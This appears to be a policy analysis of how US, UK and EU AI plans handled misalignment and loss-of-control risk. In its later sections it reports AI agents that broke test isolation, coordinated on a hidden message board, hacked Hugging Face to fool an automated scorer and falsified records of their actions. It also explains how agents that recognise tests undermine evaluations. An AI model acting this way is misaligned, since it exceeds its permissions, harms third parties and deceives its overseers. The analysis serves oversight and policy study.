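A narrower version of the claim is also weak. It holds that the plan favoured "safety" because the word reassures people, and avoided "loss of control" because the phrase might frighten the investors the plan was meant to attract. Clifford had talked about AI more intelligent than humans on television in 2023 and presumably knew how much attention such talk gets, but there is no testimony that he softened his language. Kyle, the minister who commissioned the plan, did not avoid the subject. In his February statement, published six weeks after the plan while he was still promoting it, he opened with the plan, wrote that "none of that is possible" without mitigating the risks of AI, and a few paragraphs later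 raised the danger from the models themselves.

The claim is even weaker for the European plan, because the Commission used "artificial general intelligence", itself a contested term. In July 2025 the Commission also listed loss of control in a public press release about the Code of Practice. This makes it less likely that officials avoided discussing the dangers of artificial general intelligence for fear of putting off private investors.

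### Did the words come back in 2026?

If American officials avoided certain words in 2025 because using them was politically risky, the words should have returned once that risk fell. It fell in 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. In September, Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. The same week, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted an off-switch for AI and that Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, though senators expected none of these bills to move.

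The political risk of using these terms did not deter every Republican. Senator Hawley's bill named the "loss-of-control scenario" in September 2025, though a senator can disagree with the White House more easily than its own staff can.

The White House mostly kept to the AI Action Plan's vocabulary until the summer of 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consistent approach from the plan through an executive order of December 2025 to the White House's legislative proposals of March 2026. All three made winning the race with China the priority and omitted the Biden-era safety language.

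In June, Republicans on the House science committee posted a draft of the US House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) that still did not use the words "safety", "misalignment" or "loss of control". The bill would establish in law a centre to test AI systems, with $20 million a year and no power to regulate. It lists seven security threats, from tampering with models to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards), and also covers misuse, reliability, robustness and interpretability.

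The draft's main text would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation", but its table of contents still reads "Center for AI Standards and Innovation". Somebody seems to have replaced "Standards" with "Security" and missed that line. A similar slip in the AI Action Plan that left behind a reference to loss of control would have been strong evidence that contested terms were deliberately avoided.

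By late July Jay Obernolte, a leading House Republican, was using different language. He said his FRONTIER Act would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk" and require developers to report "serious safety incidents" promptly, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

On 29 September Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026). The terms include independent audits and protections against "unintended system access", and Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed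 up the deal as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

In October a new White House task force told the companies to report incidents and warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). In early December the White House said that the companies would hire outside auditors to "monitor model safety", and the companies set dates in January for standards on control, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

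So the word "safety" returned, as we would expect if the claim were true, but it is unclear whether the terms for misalignment and loss of control did. "Unintended system access" may be the closest phrase in accounts of the accord, and it could refer to either an AI agent or a human intruder getting into a computer without permission.

The AI Action Plan does not contain the word "superintelligence", but Trump has since ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Researchers reserve the term for AI far beyond human ability, but it now officially covers ordinary systems such as a chatbot that helps people renew a passport. Federal documents from late 2026 will therefore use the term often, but rarely to discuss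 loss of control.

Two House Democrats and a Republican have gone further in a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let CAISI make companies "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight" and keep within limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) quotes the key clauses, and on that wording both misalignment and loss of control are at least "served by a measure". It also notes that none of the three main bills before Congress would override stronger state laws, and calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Most of the sponsors are Democrats, however, who had less reason to avoid these words.

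British ministers also began to write about loss of control in autumn 2026. AISI had done so publicly since spring 2025, so the ministers' later use of the phrase is poor evidence that anyone had deliberately avoided it.

The American test is flawed because the evidence for the risk changed at the same time as the pressure not to discuss it. An official who had thought loss of control remote in 2025 would also have started to talk about safety after agents hacked other organisations. To take invented figures, the word "safety" might have had a 90 percent chance of returning if officials had been avoiding it, and an 80 percent chance if they had thought the risk remote. With chances this close, its return hardly favours either explanation.

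The White House's actions are more informative. If officials had only been avoiding words, they would already have had the precautions they thought necessary, and in 2026 they could have gone back to calling them safety measures. Instead they added new ones. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that Trump signed an order in June setting up voluntary evaluations and early government access to frontier models. The audits and incident reports followed in the autumn. By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, requiring approval before a model's release would in effect only have formalised what the administration was already doing. Officials seem more likely to have changed their minds or given way to pressure than to have finally been able to say what they had thought all along. Political risk might have held back the measures in 2025 as well as the words, but in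 that case the drafters were avoiding a policy as well as its vocabulary.

CAISI's January 2026 request for advice also counts against the claim. Its staff wrote about misaligned objectives in that public document about eight months before the panic in Congress, so the word "misaligned" cannot have been forbidden throughout the executive branch. Avoidance probably helps to explain why the American plan uses "safety" only once. It explains much less well why the plan never mentions, in any vocabulary, AI systems that resist correction.

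## The case that the risk was moved under reliability and security

A government can stop using a phrase but address the same concern under another heading. Dean Ball, the American plan's main staff writer, came close to describing the plan's research on control this way soon after he left the White House. In *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, host Nathan Labenz said he would want every problem of deception or scheming solved before going into combat with an "AI battle buddy". Ball first discussed how armies move information and how the Pentagon tests weapons. He then raised interpretability and control, added "you might call control alignment", and said the area was deeply important for the military.

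The transcript is rough, and Ball may have meant that control is another word for alignment or that one kind of alignment is called control. His example makes the connection clearer. He said that when he asks o3, an OpenAI model, about AI policy, it is aware that he worked on the subject in the White House. Ball wondered how this affects the model's answers, "if at all", and thought nobody understood it well. He expected DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to invest heavily in "those exact issues".

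A model that slants its answers to suit an official is following a rule its developers presumably never intended, which makes it misaligned. So the drafter did connect the item with misalignment, although the only reason given in the item is that the armed forces need predictable systems.

Ball's remarks are weaker evidence about the plan as a whole. He made them after it was published, and his example concerns a model's candour, not whether people could switch it off. They also don't show what Kratsios, Sacks or Rubio took "control" to mean. In the same interview, Ball said that a White House staffer's job is to achieve the president's objectives, and that staff who put their own judgement first will not get far. If he wanted alignment research in the plan, he needed a reason that served those objectives, such as military usefulness.

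Ball also admitted to placing a different risk under a friendlier heading. After explaining that it would be awful if people came to know AI as the technology that made justice impossible, he said the plan's measures against fake evidence in court are really about risk, "but it's in the innovation section for a reason". The research on control is in the same section, though Ball did not say he had put it there for a similar reason.

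### What DARPA understood by "control"

DARPA, the agency that received the job, was more explicit. Its *AI Forge* (June 2026), a guide for university research teams, quotes the plan's instruction and sets out fifteen research challenges, five each on interpretability, control and robustness. The chapter on control is subtitled "Ensuring Reliable Performance". It defines AI control as techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent", and attributes failures to execute that intent to two familiar causes, a badly chosen target or a wrongly learned goal.

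Unlike the White House, DARPA uses the word "misalignment". It writes that an agent may be untrustworthy because of "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent". It asks for closed environments that could hold an automated scientist showing "rogue behavior", tests that probe for deception, and groundwork on keeping "meaningful human control" over more capable future systems. Misalignment therefore gets the grade "named" and loss of control "described". The guide also makes clear that the plan used "AI control systems" to mean control of AI, not control by AI.

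The guide is less certain evidence of what the plan was meant to do when it was written. It draws on conversations with the people who wrote the plan, so it may record what some of them had wanted all along. But it also draws on a workshop in January 2026, and DARPA's scientists might have defined control this way whatever the White House intended, since the definition would be familiar to most people in the field. The guide predates the attack on Hugging Face by a month, so it was not a response to that attack.

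There is good evidence that the American plan kept the concern about misalignment and loss of control under the word "control." The concern may not be recognized under the broader headings of reliability and security, because agencies that never spoke to Ball will read those headings in their ordinary sense.

### Reliability and misalignment

A misaligned system can be reliable by the measure its owner has chosen. Suppose a tax office trains an agent to answer letters and measures quality by the recipients' ratings. The office wants correct answers, but the agent learns that people give higher ratings when it tells them they owe less than they do. At first it does this in 60 percent of its letters. After engineers work on its consistency, it does so in 95 percent. The agent has become more reliable by the office's measure, but it now gives more people false advice.

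DARPA's definition avoids this problem because it makes human intent part of the task. An agent that flatters taxpayers is not reliably doing what the tax office wants, however high its ratings are. If everyone used "reliability" this broadly, the heading would fully cover the concern about misalignment.

The difficulty comes when someone has to write a specification. Ball told The Cognitive Revolution that he trusts the Pentagon's habit of stating the "performance characteristics" it needs before adopting a system, and that the plan's proving ground for autonomous systems would help it do so. A purchasing officer can check an error rate or a response time, but no one can yet check in the same way whether a system is pursuing what its buyer wants. The officer will therefore tend to rely on the written target, and the tax agent would easily meet such a target.

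### Security and loss of control

Security usually deals with outsiders trying to break in. When people lose control of an AI system, the threat is the system itself, which already has the passwords its owner gave it. A company can block an intruder without losing anything, but shutting down an AI agent may stop work the company depends on. An agent's misconduct may also look much like its ordinary work, since it uses the same account for both. And unlike a stolen password, which opens one account, a fault that a model picked up in training is present in every copy of the model.

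Some security methods work as well against threats from inside a network as against those from outside. DARPA proposes applying "zero trust" to agents. Under this principle, being inside the network is not enough to gain access, so the protection is the same whether the threat is a thief, a careless employee or the agent itself. Security engineers are better prepared for containment than for any other part of the loss-of-control problem.

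The phrase "insider threats" in the American plan could include misaligned AI models. In AGORA's copy, one item calls for officials to help AI developers protect their innovations from "malicious cyber actors, insider threats, and others". The EU's Code of Practice counts AI models among insider threats, and on that reading the American item would cover a model that tried to copy itself to outside systems. But the White House does not define the phrase, and the item is about protecting American companies' secrets, so it probably refers to employees.

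DARPA's guide also shows how a concern can get lost under the heading of security. In the chapter on robustness, DARPA judges that the benefits of continual learning, in which a model keeps learning after its release, "outweigh the risks", but the risks it then discusses all come from adversaries who feed the model bad data. Even without tampering, a model that keeps learning could drift towards a goal nobody chose, as the tax agent did in training. A research team could still take up this problem under the chapter on control, which includes the question of how to keep models steerable when conditions change.

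### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose an agent passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.003. Any higher failure rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 percent of the time, so the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the agent fails in fewer than about 0.3 percent of cases. As a rule of thumb, when an agent passes every test, this limit is three divided by the number of tests.

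Such testing is useful for everyday errors but much less useful for rare, disastrous acts. A tax office might accept an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day and could still fail on about 30 of them. Ruling out an act that happens once in a million cases would take about three million tests without a failure.

The calculation also works only if the agent behaves the same way in real use as in tests. Suppose the agent recognises a share *r* of tests, never misbehaves in those, and misbehaves at a rate *q* the rest of the time, including in real use. Failures can then occur only in the tests it doesn't recognise, so testing puts a limit on (1 − *r*) × *q*, and the limit on *q* itself can be much higher. The shares in the table are invented.

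| Share of tests the agent recognises | Highest failure rate in use that fits 1,000 clean tests |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 50% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |
| All | No limit |

More tests would lower every figure except the last. If the agent recognises every test, a million clean results are no better evidence of how it behaves in use than ten are.

DARPA treats this as a current problem. It warns in its guide that capable agents which learn they are in a test environment can "game" today's evaluations, and it asks for tests that change faster than the systems can adapt. It gives no figure for how often agents recognise a test, so we cannot tell which row of the table applies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 knew they were being scored, because they had read the research paper describing their test and reasoned about how the scorer would judge them. They tried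 to fool the scorer, whereas the table assumes that agents behave better when they know they are being tested. When agents do this, a clean record is not even good evidence that they did the task.

### Which measures still help

The table sorts the American plan's main measures by whether they would still help if officials were unaware that the measures might relate to misalignment.

| Measure | Stated purpose | Misalignment | Loss of control |
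|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability research | Predictable systems for defence | Helps | Helps |
| Research on AI control | Predictable systems for defence | Helps | Helps |
| Evaluations | Performance and reliability | Helps if testers look beyond the score | Does not help |
| Incident response | Limiting damage when systems fail | Does not help | Helps after the event |
| High-security data centres | Keeping out foreign states | Does not help | May help by accident |
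| Adversarial robustness | Resisting attack | Does not help | Does not help |
| Secure-by-design systems | Resisting "spurious or malicious inputs" | Does not help | Does not help |
| Tests of frontier models for national security | Weapons, cyberattacks and security flaws | Does not help as written | Does not help as written |

Interpretability holds up best because it does not rely on how an agent behaves in tests. An agent that recognises a test can change its behaviour, but the internal workings that produce that behaviour may be harder to disguise. Evaluations depend much more on what their designers look for.

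The data centres are a borderline case. The plan calls for them to withstand "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", and some of the barriers against foreign agencies might also stop a model from escaping. But nobody would check whether they did without considering the model itself a possible threat.

In Britain, the nearest equivalent is Clifford's proposal for tools to check that AI systems "work as intended". These tools share the weakness in the testing calculation, perhaps to a greater degree, because a standard tool gives every product much the same test, which a model could learn to recognise. They would also be used only on products that someone is considering buying. But Clifford delegated loss of control to AISI more than he moved it under assurance, and AISI has kept studying it under a name that includes "Security". Work under a security heading can still address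 loss of control if the researchers include it explicitly in their agenda.

In the Commission's plan, "trustworthy AI" mostly means compliance with European law and conveys almost nothing about misalignment. The EU addressed that concern in the AI Act and the Code of Practice instead.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known software flaws. Errors in the test made some tasks impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the agents did next. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them.

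OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files within days, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments to others. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them on tasks they could not do. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

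No one had told the agents to do this, so it was not misuse. They were pursuing a passing score when their developers wanted an honest attempt, which is the same kind of misalignment as the dashboard agent's. It was also a loss of control in the ordinary sense, since hundreds of agents spent several days doing things that OpenAI had tried to prevent. It fell well short of the international report's definition of loss of control, because the runs ended.

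Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans"; their deception was mostly aimed at the scorer. They did try to falsify the records of their own actions, and the investigators found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, all of them small trials that were easy to notice.

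| Heading | Would it have caught the incident? | Who would have had to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | No, a successful cheat would have counted as a pass | The OpenAI staff who ran the test |
| Security | In part | OpenAI, to isolate its agents; Hugging Face, to defend itself |
| Interpretability and control | Possibly, if somebody had been watching the agents' reasoning | OpenAI |
| Incident response | No, but it could have limited the damage | Both companies, then any agency they called |
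| Assurance tools (UK) | No, the main model involved was for internal use | A buyer, if OpenAI ever sold the model |
| "Trustworthy AI" (EU) | Not by itself; the Code expects companies to contain their models | OpenAI, and the AI Office if the Act covers testing |

Reliability is the worst fit for this case. According to Greenblatt, within four hours of setting up the board the agents had a cheat that worked on every task. They kept going because they believed the scorer would also check how they had got the answer. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had not switched on such a check, so the cheat would have earned full marks. Anyone following the scores would have seen agents getting better at impossible tasks, and would have had reason for suspicion only if they already knew the tasks were broken.

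The risk fits better under security than under reliability. For Hugging Face, the incident was an intrusion, and ordinary defences were relevant whoever the intruder was. Stricter isolation at OpenAI could have kept the agents from finding one another. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Isolation does not change an agent's aim, and when hundreds of agents share what they learn, all of them can use a gap that one finds.

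Monitoring the agents' written reasoning may have been the best chance to catch them early. When one agent discovered the board, it wrote, "We've found other agents!" A monitor reading that line would have had good reason to raise an alarm. The investigators' remit did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards should have caught it.

The plan's remedy for uncertainty about AI is more evaluation, but this incident happened during an evaluation. The plan's item on incident response covers failures in critical services, not tests inside a company. The government has since begun to fill that gap. By late 2026, NIST had issued key practices for incident readiness and response in the training and evaluation of what it now calls "super intelligence". This was more than a year after the plan was published, and followed at least one serious attack.

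Every answer in the last column begins with a company or depends on one. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the body, formerly CAISI, as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research, a role that does not include detecting when a company's agents have escaped.

Even the investigation took place at OpenAI's invitation, and the company chose the dates it covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the text. The investigators spent six days on its premises, found the company forthcoming, and say they stand by their conclusions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI released its own 37-page account on the same day as their 91-page analysis. According to Greenblatt, the agents had used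 such boards in training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems continued after 13 July, but both were outside the investigation's scope.

METR had already asked for a more regular process, in which companies log every such incident and independent researchers investigate the worst ones or at least review the findings, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one.

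### Funding, agreement and responsibility

The case for reclassifying the risk under reliability and security is that people who disagree about it can still agree to fund the research. An official who thinks loss of control is a fantasy may still want dependable drones. Some advocates recognized this before the White House released its AI Action Plan. In *Emerging Technology*, a set of proposals from the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington, one author urged the White House to make "AI assurance and security" a research priority in the plan and gave DARPA as an example of an agency that could contribute.

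The approach brought people together. Eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies attended DARPA's workshop in January 2026, and DARPA writes that they reached consensus on the research challenges. Alignment researchers could also recognise their subject in the mention of "internal misalignment", and the call to universities also appeared as *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* on LessWrong, a forum where many of them write.

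It is less clear whether the approach won money. By late 2026 DARPA and the National Science Foundation had launched the programme, but there was no public sign that it had paid for any research. NSF announced in June that a nonprofit would run a forum from that summer, and DARPA's *AI Forge* page reports nearly 130 responses from universities. In its request for information, DARPA expected to make "several" awards a year, each worth between $750,000 and $3 million or more. First-round projects could cost at most $1.5 million, not counting computing power, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page on the programme's portal. The same page lists 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. The first round has closed to applicants, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge*, and the organisers promised a schedule for the next one on 23 October. If "several"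 means five, a year of projects at the first round's limit would cost $7.5 million, well under the £15 million that Britain and its partners put into the Alignment Project. Each project lasts twelve months, so the earliest results will arrive more than two years after the White House asked for them.

The research questions have become more ambitious. For the second round, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists a challenge on controlling AI systems that do research by themselves, and the question of whether people can "maintain effective authority over agents" as AI becomes more capable. This question is very close to one about loss of control, which suggests that the concern has grown stronger under the heading of reliability and security, at least at DARPA.

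Critics of reclassification can accept all of this and still object that it makes nobody responsible for the risk. DARPA funds research, CAISI arranges tests with companies that agree to them, and the Department of Homeland Security deals with attacks on infrastructure. Each could do its job well while an agent with a faulty goal went from training into use. NIST has since started an initiative on standards for AI agents and plans research on their security and identity, to enable new uses and "promote trusted adoption". But an agent with a verified identity and no security flaws could still hide failing machines from its dashboard.

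Putting the risk under this heading also limits the answers that researchers can give. DARPA wants ways to correct an agent while it works "without degrading mission performance", and containment that does not reduce effectiveness. These are sensible requirements for a product, but they make human control fit around the mission. A team could find that a certain kind of agent cannot yet be controlled well enough to deploy. DARPA would presumably want to hear that, but the plan gives no office the job of acting on it.
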